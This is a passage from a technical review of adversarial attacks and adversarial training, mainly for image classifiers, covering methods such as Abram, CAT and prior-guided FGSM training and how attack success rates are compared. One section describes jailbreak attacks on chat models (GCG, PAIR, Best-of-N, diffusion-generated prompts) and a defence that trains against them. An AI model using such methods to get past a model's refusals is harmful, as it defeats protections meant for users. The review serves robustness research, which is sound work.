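| Sample from the Bayesian adversary | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 62.5% | 55.8% |
| Mean of the Bayesian adversary | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 63.7% | 55.8% |

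On CIFAR-10, Abram gives almost no protection against Auto-PGD, even though it computes ten attack gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM training. The settings probably explain much of this, because they made Abram train on something close to random noise. Ding and colleagues trained with γ = 1 and a step size of 16/255, so each Langevin step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to every pixel value. The ball extends only 0.063 in each direction, so about 86% of pixel values land outside it and the projection moves them to its edge. A loss gradient of 0.05 at every pixel value would let FGSM raise the loss by almost 10, but it would move a particle by only 0.003 per step.

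Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram can effectively prevent some attacks, especially Bayesian ones. However, the Bayesian attacks also barely affected the FGSM-trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 they reduced Abram's accuracy more than that of the FGSM-trained networks. These attacks use the raw gradient, which is tiny when the network is confident, whereas PGD under L∞ takes a full-sized step regardless of the gradient's size. The attack settings are also uncertain. For CIFAR-10, the journal version gives γ = 1,000 and the 2024 preprint gives γ = 0.001, but the results are identical. The lower value would make the attack almost pure noise.

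They also report results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the figure for FGSM training is 62.60% on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 that is higher than the network's accuracy without an attack, so it is probably a copying error.

### Short chains carried between weight updates

Wang and colleagues also describe the inner maximisation as a Markov chain, and blame the cost of adversarial training on running a long chain for every weight update. One update changes the network only slightly, so the perturbation from before the update should still be a good starting point afterwards. Their method, contrastive adversarial training (CAT), borrows from contrastive divergence, which trains probability models with a few MCMC steps instead of a full run. For each batch, CAT proceeds as follows:

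1. Add uniform random noise to the images.
2. Take K attack steps.
3. Update the weights using the attacked images.
4. Continue the attack from the same images, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T weight updates.

CAT also changes the loss that guides the attack. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's scores is normally f − y, where f is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. CAT adds the change in f since the previous round. If the probability of the correct label has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, CAT changes its entry in the gradient from −0.5 to −0.6, so the attack pushes harder in a direction that is already lowering that probability.

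After the random start, CAT adds no noise and has no acceptance step, so it is a gradient attack that keeps its progress between weight updates, not a sampler that averages over attacks.

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They tested each network with 20-step PGD, PGD with momentum, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the table gives the lowest of the three accuracies. Free and YOPO are earlier methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training.

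| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 87.1% | 44.4% | 2,602 minutes |
| Free | 84.3% | 46.7% | 646 minutes |
| YOPO | 84.7% | 46.4% | 457 minutes |
| CAT | 85.4% | 52.4% | 672 minutes |

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, CAT's lowest accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 35.3% for PGD training and 29.4% for Free. CAT took a third as long as PGD training.

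On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, CAT kept 49.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 41.6% for PGD training. The PGD baseline looks weak, since one-step training with a good starting point has exceeded 53% with a similar network and the same budget. Wang and colleagues trained the baseline for 105 epochs, but PGD training works better if it stops early. They also did not use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that often finds adversarial examples PGD misses. CAT's lead is therefore uncertain, though continuing an earlier attack is a sound way to save computation.

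Wang and colleagues also retrained a network on adversarial examples that HMCAM generated from only 50 natural images. They report that it was about as robust as networks trained on attacks generated from up to 100 times as many images. They tested robustness using PGD with momentum and a perturbation budget of only 2/255, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

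FGSM training takes less computation than PGD training but can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network still withstands FGSM after some epochs, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it on CIFAR-10 by measuring how often the training attacks fooled the network. With FGSM from the original image, that rate and the accuracy under PGD both collapsed at about epoch 20. A random start delayed the collapse to about epoch 74. Training with two PGD steps did not collapse in 110 epochs.

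Two-step PGD is the same as FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial. Jia and colleagues get such a starting point without an extra gradient by reusing perturbations from earlier in training. They call these a prior, in the loose sense. With δₜ for the stored perturbation, the update is

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δₜ, y)))

They tried three sources for the starting point:

- The previous batch, whose perturbations belong to different images.
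- The same image in the previous epoch.
- A running total of the image's gradient signs over all earlier epochs, in which older signs count for less.

They also add a regulariser to the training loss:

L(x + δ, y) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

δ₀ is the starting perturbation, δ is the perturbation after the FGSM step, and f is the network's output. If the output changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) during the step, the penalty is 0.32λ. FGSM can fail when the loss curves sharply between the two points. The penalty discourages this and trains the network to resist both old and new perturbations.

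None of the three versions collapsed. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 73 minutes of training. "Best" is the most robust network saved during training, and "last" is the final one.

| Starting point | No attack, best | 50-step PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous batch | 83.2% | 53.2% | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch | 82.8% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 46.8% |
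| Running total | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Perturbations from unrelated images work almost as well as those from the same image, so most of the benefit does not depend on knowing how each image is vulnerable. Even using the running total improves accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.5 percentage points over using the previous batch.

It also needs far more storage. Keeping a perturbation and a running total for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per value. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 1.5 terabytes. Using the previous batch avoids this problem.

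These robustness figures are more credible than those for Abram or CAT. AutoAttack includes a query attack that needs no gradients, so uninformative gradients alone would not protect the network. The trained network is also an ordinary classifier with no random parts or detectors that would need a specially designed attack. The drop of about five points from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that CAT's accuracy would fall under AutoAttack too.

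Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, extend the method by weighting past gradients according to how good the resulting adversarial examples were, and by averaging the network's weights over training. Simple weight averaging helped little because some of the saved networks were not robust, so the researchers vary how quickly earlier weights lose influence on the average. They report better robustness than other fast training methods with little extra computation.

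### Covering more prompts

For language models, a lack of variety in the training prompts may limit robustness more than the choice of attack used in training. A chatbot trained to refuse an optimised jailbreak may still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that existing methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but train on too few kinds of prompt.

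Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the diffusion language model attack by Lüdke and colleagues to generate prompts x for a given harmful response y. For each prompt, it then looks for a change δ to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model) that maximises

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this maximum, while a KL penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original ones. DAT averages over prompts but still trains against the worst case around each one, whereas Ding and colleagues replace the worst case with an average.

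Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour, 1,600 in total. They trained versions of two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. One baseline trained with the same embedding attack on a fixed set of prompts, for the same number of weight updates. They tuned the settings on that baseline and reused them for DAT, so tuning should not have favoured DAT.

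The theory behind DAT does not explain this success. Hu and colleagues prove that the average worst-case loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the true average by at most 2Mε, where M is a limit on the size of the loss and ε is the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and real ones. But DAT trains on only the most effective 1.6% of the generated prompts. Even with a perfect diffusion model, this selection would create a distance of about 0.98 and a bound of 1.97M, which is almost uninformative because the two averages can never differ by more than 2M. The selection also moves training back towards the worst case, so some of the gain could come from that rather than from better coverage.

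The tests used 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark, and several attacks. GCG uses the defended model's gradients, so it can adapt to the new weights. PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt in response to the defended model's answers. Best-of-N and the diffusion attack rely on many attempts. The diffusion attack also generated the training prompts, so resistance to it is weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks. The same judge model, StrongREJECT, selected the training prompts and scored the final answers, so any type of harmful answer it overlooks could be missing from both training and testing.

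## How should reported attack success be compared?

Two papers can report very different success rates for the same attack without either being wrong, because they may attack different images, allow different perturbations or define success differently. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know:

- the norm and the perturbation budget
- whether the attack is targeted or untargeted
- the victims, and how their developers trained them
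- which images the attacker used, and whether the victim classified them correctly beforehand
- the limit on queries
- the number of gradient evaluations, including those used to train a surrogate
- the number of samples per input, and how many of them have to work

Attacks without a pixel budget also need a human check, such as SCOOTER, that the image still shows its original class.

### Rates that look comparable

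*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compiles published results for 20 black-box attacks without rerunning them. It classifies each result by whether success requires a wrong label, a limited number of queries and a limited perturbation. On Inception-v3, the query attack ZO-ADMM has a reported success rate of at least 98%. Square, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss, has a reported rate of 92.2%. But ZO-ADMM's rate counts any wrong label as a success, however large the perturbation, while Square's also requires an L2 distance of at most 5.

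Success rates can mislead even when reported with query counts, because the attacks may have had different perturbation budgets. On Inception-v3, the same compilation lists P-RGF at 98.1% with 745 queries and Square at 92.2% with 1,100, which makes P-RGF look better, but P-RGF had an L2 budget of about 16.4. When both attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.05, Square reached 99.7% with 197 queries and P-RGF reached 97.3% with 812.

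The choice of images matters most for adversarially trained victims, which make many mistakes without any attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested over 100 transfer attacks and counted every wrong label as a success. The weakest attacks all scored about 40% against its adversarially trained network, so the network probably misclassified most of those images without any attack. If it got 39% of all the images wrong without an attack, then Li and colleagues' basic Bayesian attack, which scored 48.6%, caused the network to misclassify only about 16% of the images it had originally classified correctly. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids this problem by counting only changes in the victim's prediction.

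Transfer attacks can also depend on knowledge that their designers don't mention. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks inadvertently use the victim's training dataset and its number of classes, which a true black-box attacker would not know. A posterior p(w | D) makes the dataset assumption explicit because it conditions on the training data D.

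Small differences in success rate may be due to chance. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.6 percentage points. Testing two attacks on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because only images on which exactly one attack succeeds affect the difference. If the first attack alone succeeds on 60 images and the second alone succeeds on 40, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.

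### One success in fifty samples

A sampler can return many candidates for one input. If each sample independently has a 5% chance of fooling the victim, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The sampler therefore succeeds on 92% of inputs, but it has 50 attempts at each one. Comparing it with a single PGD run that succeeds on 80% would be unfair to PGD. A fair comparison gives PGD 50 random restarts and counts successes in the same way.

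Other ways of counting give very different figures for the same sampler. The average success rate per sample is 5%, the chance that at least one of five samples works is 23%, and the chance that all five work is about 0.00003%. HMCAM's tests on commercial face recognition required all five to work.

The figure of 92% also assumes that all inputs are equally vulnerable. If samples work 10% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the other half, the average per sample is still 5%, but 50 samples succeed on only about 50% of inputs. Researchers should therefore measure success at several numbers of samples instead of extrapolating from the average. When c of n independent samples work on an input, an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of k would work is

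1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), for k ≤ n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If three of 50 samples work, the estimate for ten samples is about 0.50.

The attacker also has to find out which sample worked. A white-box attacker can test all 50 samples on their own copy of the victim model. A transfer attacker has to submit them to the victim, so a transfer attack with 50 samples is a query attack that uses up to 50 queries.

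### Matching the computation

Equal numbers of samples do not guarantee equal computation. If an attack draws K samples with T steps each and computes G gradients per step, its cost per input is

K · T · G + F/N

where F is the number of gradients used to train the surrogate and N is the number of inputs attacked. For Li and colleagues' extended attack, fine-tuning adds about 7,600 gradients per image over 5,000 images, about six times as many as the attack itself uses, but only 38 over a million images.

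Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair either. Wang and colleagues allowed ten steps for each untargeted attack, but some attacks compute several gradients per step, at nearby points or on transformed copies of the input, and average them. Ten steps also suit some methods better than others. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that several momentum attacks did best with ten steps and got worse with more, while most other attacks levelled off at about 50. A fairer test would give each attack the same total number of gradients, let its designers decide how to divide them, and plot success against the total.

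Comparisons should also plot attack success against the perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues found that success rose unusually fast with the budget for four attacks, including FIA, that suppress an image's features or move it away from its class, so a test at 16/255 alone would favour them.

### Results under one protocol

Zheng and colleagues' BlackboxBench covers 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks published up to 2023. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it uses budgets of 0.03 under L∞ and 3 under L2, and allows query attacks 10,000 queries. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across tests on five random sets of 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues' benchmark is newer but covers only transfer attacks, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

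| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| P-RGF (2019) | Close to the leader of 16 attacks that use the victim's scores | Not tested |
| LGV (2022) | Among the stronger transfer attacks | 58.8%, seventh of eight ensemble attacks |
| Basic Bayesian attack (2023) | First for targeted transfer | 74.1%, first of eight ensemble attacks |
| ANDA (2024) | Not tested | 62.4%, seventh of 27 gradient-based attacks |

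In BlackboxBench, NES and the bandit attack did worse than P-RGF and the other attacks that combine queries with a surrogate. P-RGF also did at least as well as Square at every budget, whereas Square ranked higher in Mahmood and Rathbun's compilation. Both results could be right, because P-RGF's success depends on the attacker's surrogate, which Square doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues' averages understate the Bayesian attack's lead over other ensemble attacks because they include four victims that also served as surrogates. On the other nine victims, the Bayesian attack has an average success rate of 63.0%, compared with 52.2% for a plain ensemble and 44.4% for LGV.

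Eight attacks from other categories had a higher overall average success rate than the Bayesian attack, though not all of them used the same surrogate. The best, OPS, reached 91.2% by averaging over transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, without using a posterior over weights.

Wang and colleagues also found that some attacks had looked like progress because they were compared with weak baselines. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, well below the 52.7% of VMI-FGSM, which reduces the variance of the gradient. Input transformations often work better than changes to the gradient step, so comparing a new transformation only with gradient-step methods favors the transformation.

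A benchmark can also understate an attack. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, FIA averaged an 87.4% success rate against four ordinary victims in Fang and colleagues' paper on ANDA. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reached only 71.2%, 65.8% and 40.2% against three ordinary convolutional networks. The victims differed, but a gap this large suggests that the settings for FIA did too.

An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), compares more than 30 transfer attacks and looks for input transformations and optimisers that work well together. BlackboxBench and *Back in Black* include no attacks based on Bayesian optimisation, so the evidence for those attacks comes mainly from papers proposing new versions of them.

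### Victims trained to resist attacks

Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. A hardened Swin-L, a large image transformer, ranked first on the leaderboard. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on surrogate models, then uses queries to search the generator's inputs. BASES uses queries to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble.

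| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Square, which uses no surrogate, did better against the hardened networks, with success rates of 16.1% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on Swin-L. In a separate test on a hardened ResNet-50, running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate only from 15.2% to 16.4%.

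Matching the surrogate more closely to the target helped more. GHOST, which makes random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, succeeded on 0.5% of images against Swin-L with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2% with a hardened one. BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6% after Djilani and colleagues added hardened networks to its ensemble. LGV gained less consistently, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that its high learning rate removes some of the surrogate's robustness before the attack begins.

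However, hardened surrogates work badly against ordinary victims. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to a hardened surrogate cut GHOST's success rate from 49.4% to 18.0%. A single average over both kinds of victim would hide this trade-off and depend mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

### Why AutoAttack remains the standard

White-box tests usually start with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that stays the same when the target model multiplies all its scores by a constant, so inflated scores alone do not make the gradient vanish.

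AutoAttack doesn't need tuning for each victim, so its results are easier to compare across papers. It was also much stronger than the black-box attacks in Djilani and colleagues' tests, succeeding 43.8% of the time on the hardened ResNet-50 and 26.0% on Swin-L. But a defence that does well against AutoAttack may do badly against other attacks. One defence that combined a hardened network with an ordinary one resisted AutoAttack slightly better than Swin-L did, but was much worse than Swin-L against several transfer attacks, probably because the ordinary network resembled their surrogates. Defences with random parts or detectors also need attacks designed for them, as Feng and colleagues' work on Bayesian networks shows.

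A sampler could be worth adding to AutoAttack even if its own success rate is low. Suppose AutoAttack breaks 440 of 1,000 images. A sampler that breaks 400 of those same images adds nothing, while one that breaks only 100, including 15 that AutoAttack missed, raises the total to 455. Its designers would have to show that extra PGD restarts with the same number of gradients do not find those 15, and that the sampler works on new victim models without retuning its temperature or step size. The published tests of HMCAM and of Ding and colleagues' Bayesian adversary give a separate success rate for each attack, so they do not show how many new images either sampler would add.

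### Controls that isolate the Bayesian part

A Bayesian attack often adds noise, averaging and extra computation all at once. Each possible explanation for its success needs a control that keeps everything else the same:

| Possible source of the gain | Control | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Random noise of similar size that ignores the posterior | Gubri and colleagues, for LGV |
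| Averaging over networks | Ordinary networks with the same total training time | Gubri and colleagues, for cSGLD |
| Momentum and step rule | The same updates in one run without sampling | HMCAM's ablation |
| Random acceptance | A rule that accepts only improvements | Xu and colleagues, for R&R |
| The prior's content | The same formula with an uninformative prior | Sahu and colleagues |
| A smaller search space | Random draws from the same space | Missing from Shukla and colleagues' label-only tests |

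For attacks that fine-tune the surrogate and then sample around it, the most informative experiment measures success with neither step, with each step alone, and with both. Suppose the success rate is 20% with neither, 60% with fine-tuning alone, 30% with sampling alone, and 65% with both. Sampling adds ten points to the original network but only five to the fine-tuned one, so most of the final gain comes from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' ablation of their extended attack lacks the two versions without sampling, while Gubri and colleagues' tests of LGV come closer to covering all four.

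Gains from using a posterior can also overlap with those from simpler methods. Zheng and colleagues combined pairs of transfer attacks. The best result, 78.5%, came from using SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image, with an ensemble of ordinary networks. SIA worked less well with LGV or the Bayesian attack. They suggest that heavily transformed images are less natural inputs for networks sampled around one surrogate than for well-trained networks. An attacker who already uses strong transformations may therefore gain less from adding a posterior than results for the posterior alone suggest.

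### Diversity, coverage and convergence

Success rates do not show whether a sampler draws from the distribution it is meant to sample. Pixel distance is a poor measure of diversity, because two images can differ at every pixel and still exploit the same weakness. Counting how often at least one of several samples works is more informative, since samples that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together. For language models, Kwon and colleagues' count of distinct successful prompts is the clearest published measure of diversity among the samplers.

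Coverage is the share of all adversarial inputs, or kinds of input, that the sampler finds. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the full set for a real network. Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS on artificial functions for which they knew the full set. For a real network, researchers could estimate coverage with a method used to count wild animals. If one search finds 60 kinds of attack, an independent search finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30 = 100, so the first search covered about 60%. This coverage estimate is too high if both searches miss the same difficult kinds.

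To check convergence, researchers can start several chains far apart and compare them. Let W be the average variance of the loss within a chain and V the variance of the chains' mean losses. For long chains, the usual statistic is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + V/W)

Values close to 1 suggest that the chains no longer depend on their starting points. If V equals W, R̂ is 1.41, and the samples still depend heavily on them. Even a value of 1 does not prove that the sampling is correct, because all the chains may have missed the same region or the algorithm may have converged to the wrong distribution.

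A test with a known answer can reveal that a sampler is drawing from the wrong distribution. In the earlier example of a linear loss over 3,072 pixel values, a correct sampler at a temperature of 0.001 raises the loss by 6.96 on average, out of a possible 10. A sampler that averages 9.9 is optimising, while an average of 0.1 means it is adding little more than noise.

Published work offers more proofs of convergence than measurements of it. Both Zhang, Zhang and Wischik and Ding et al. rely on theorems that do not show that a short run on a real network has reached its stated distribution. For text attacks that stop at the first success, comparing them with other search methods that use the same amount of computation is a better test than convergence.
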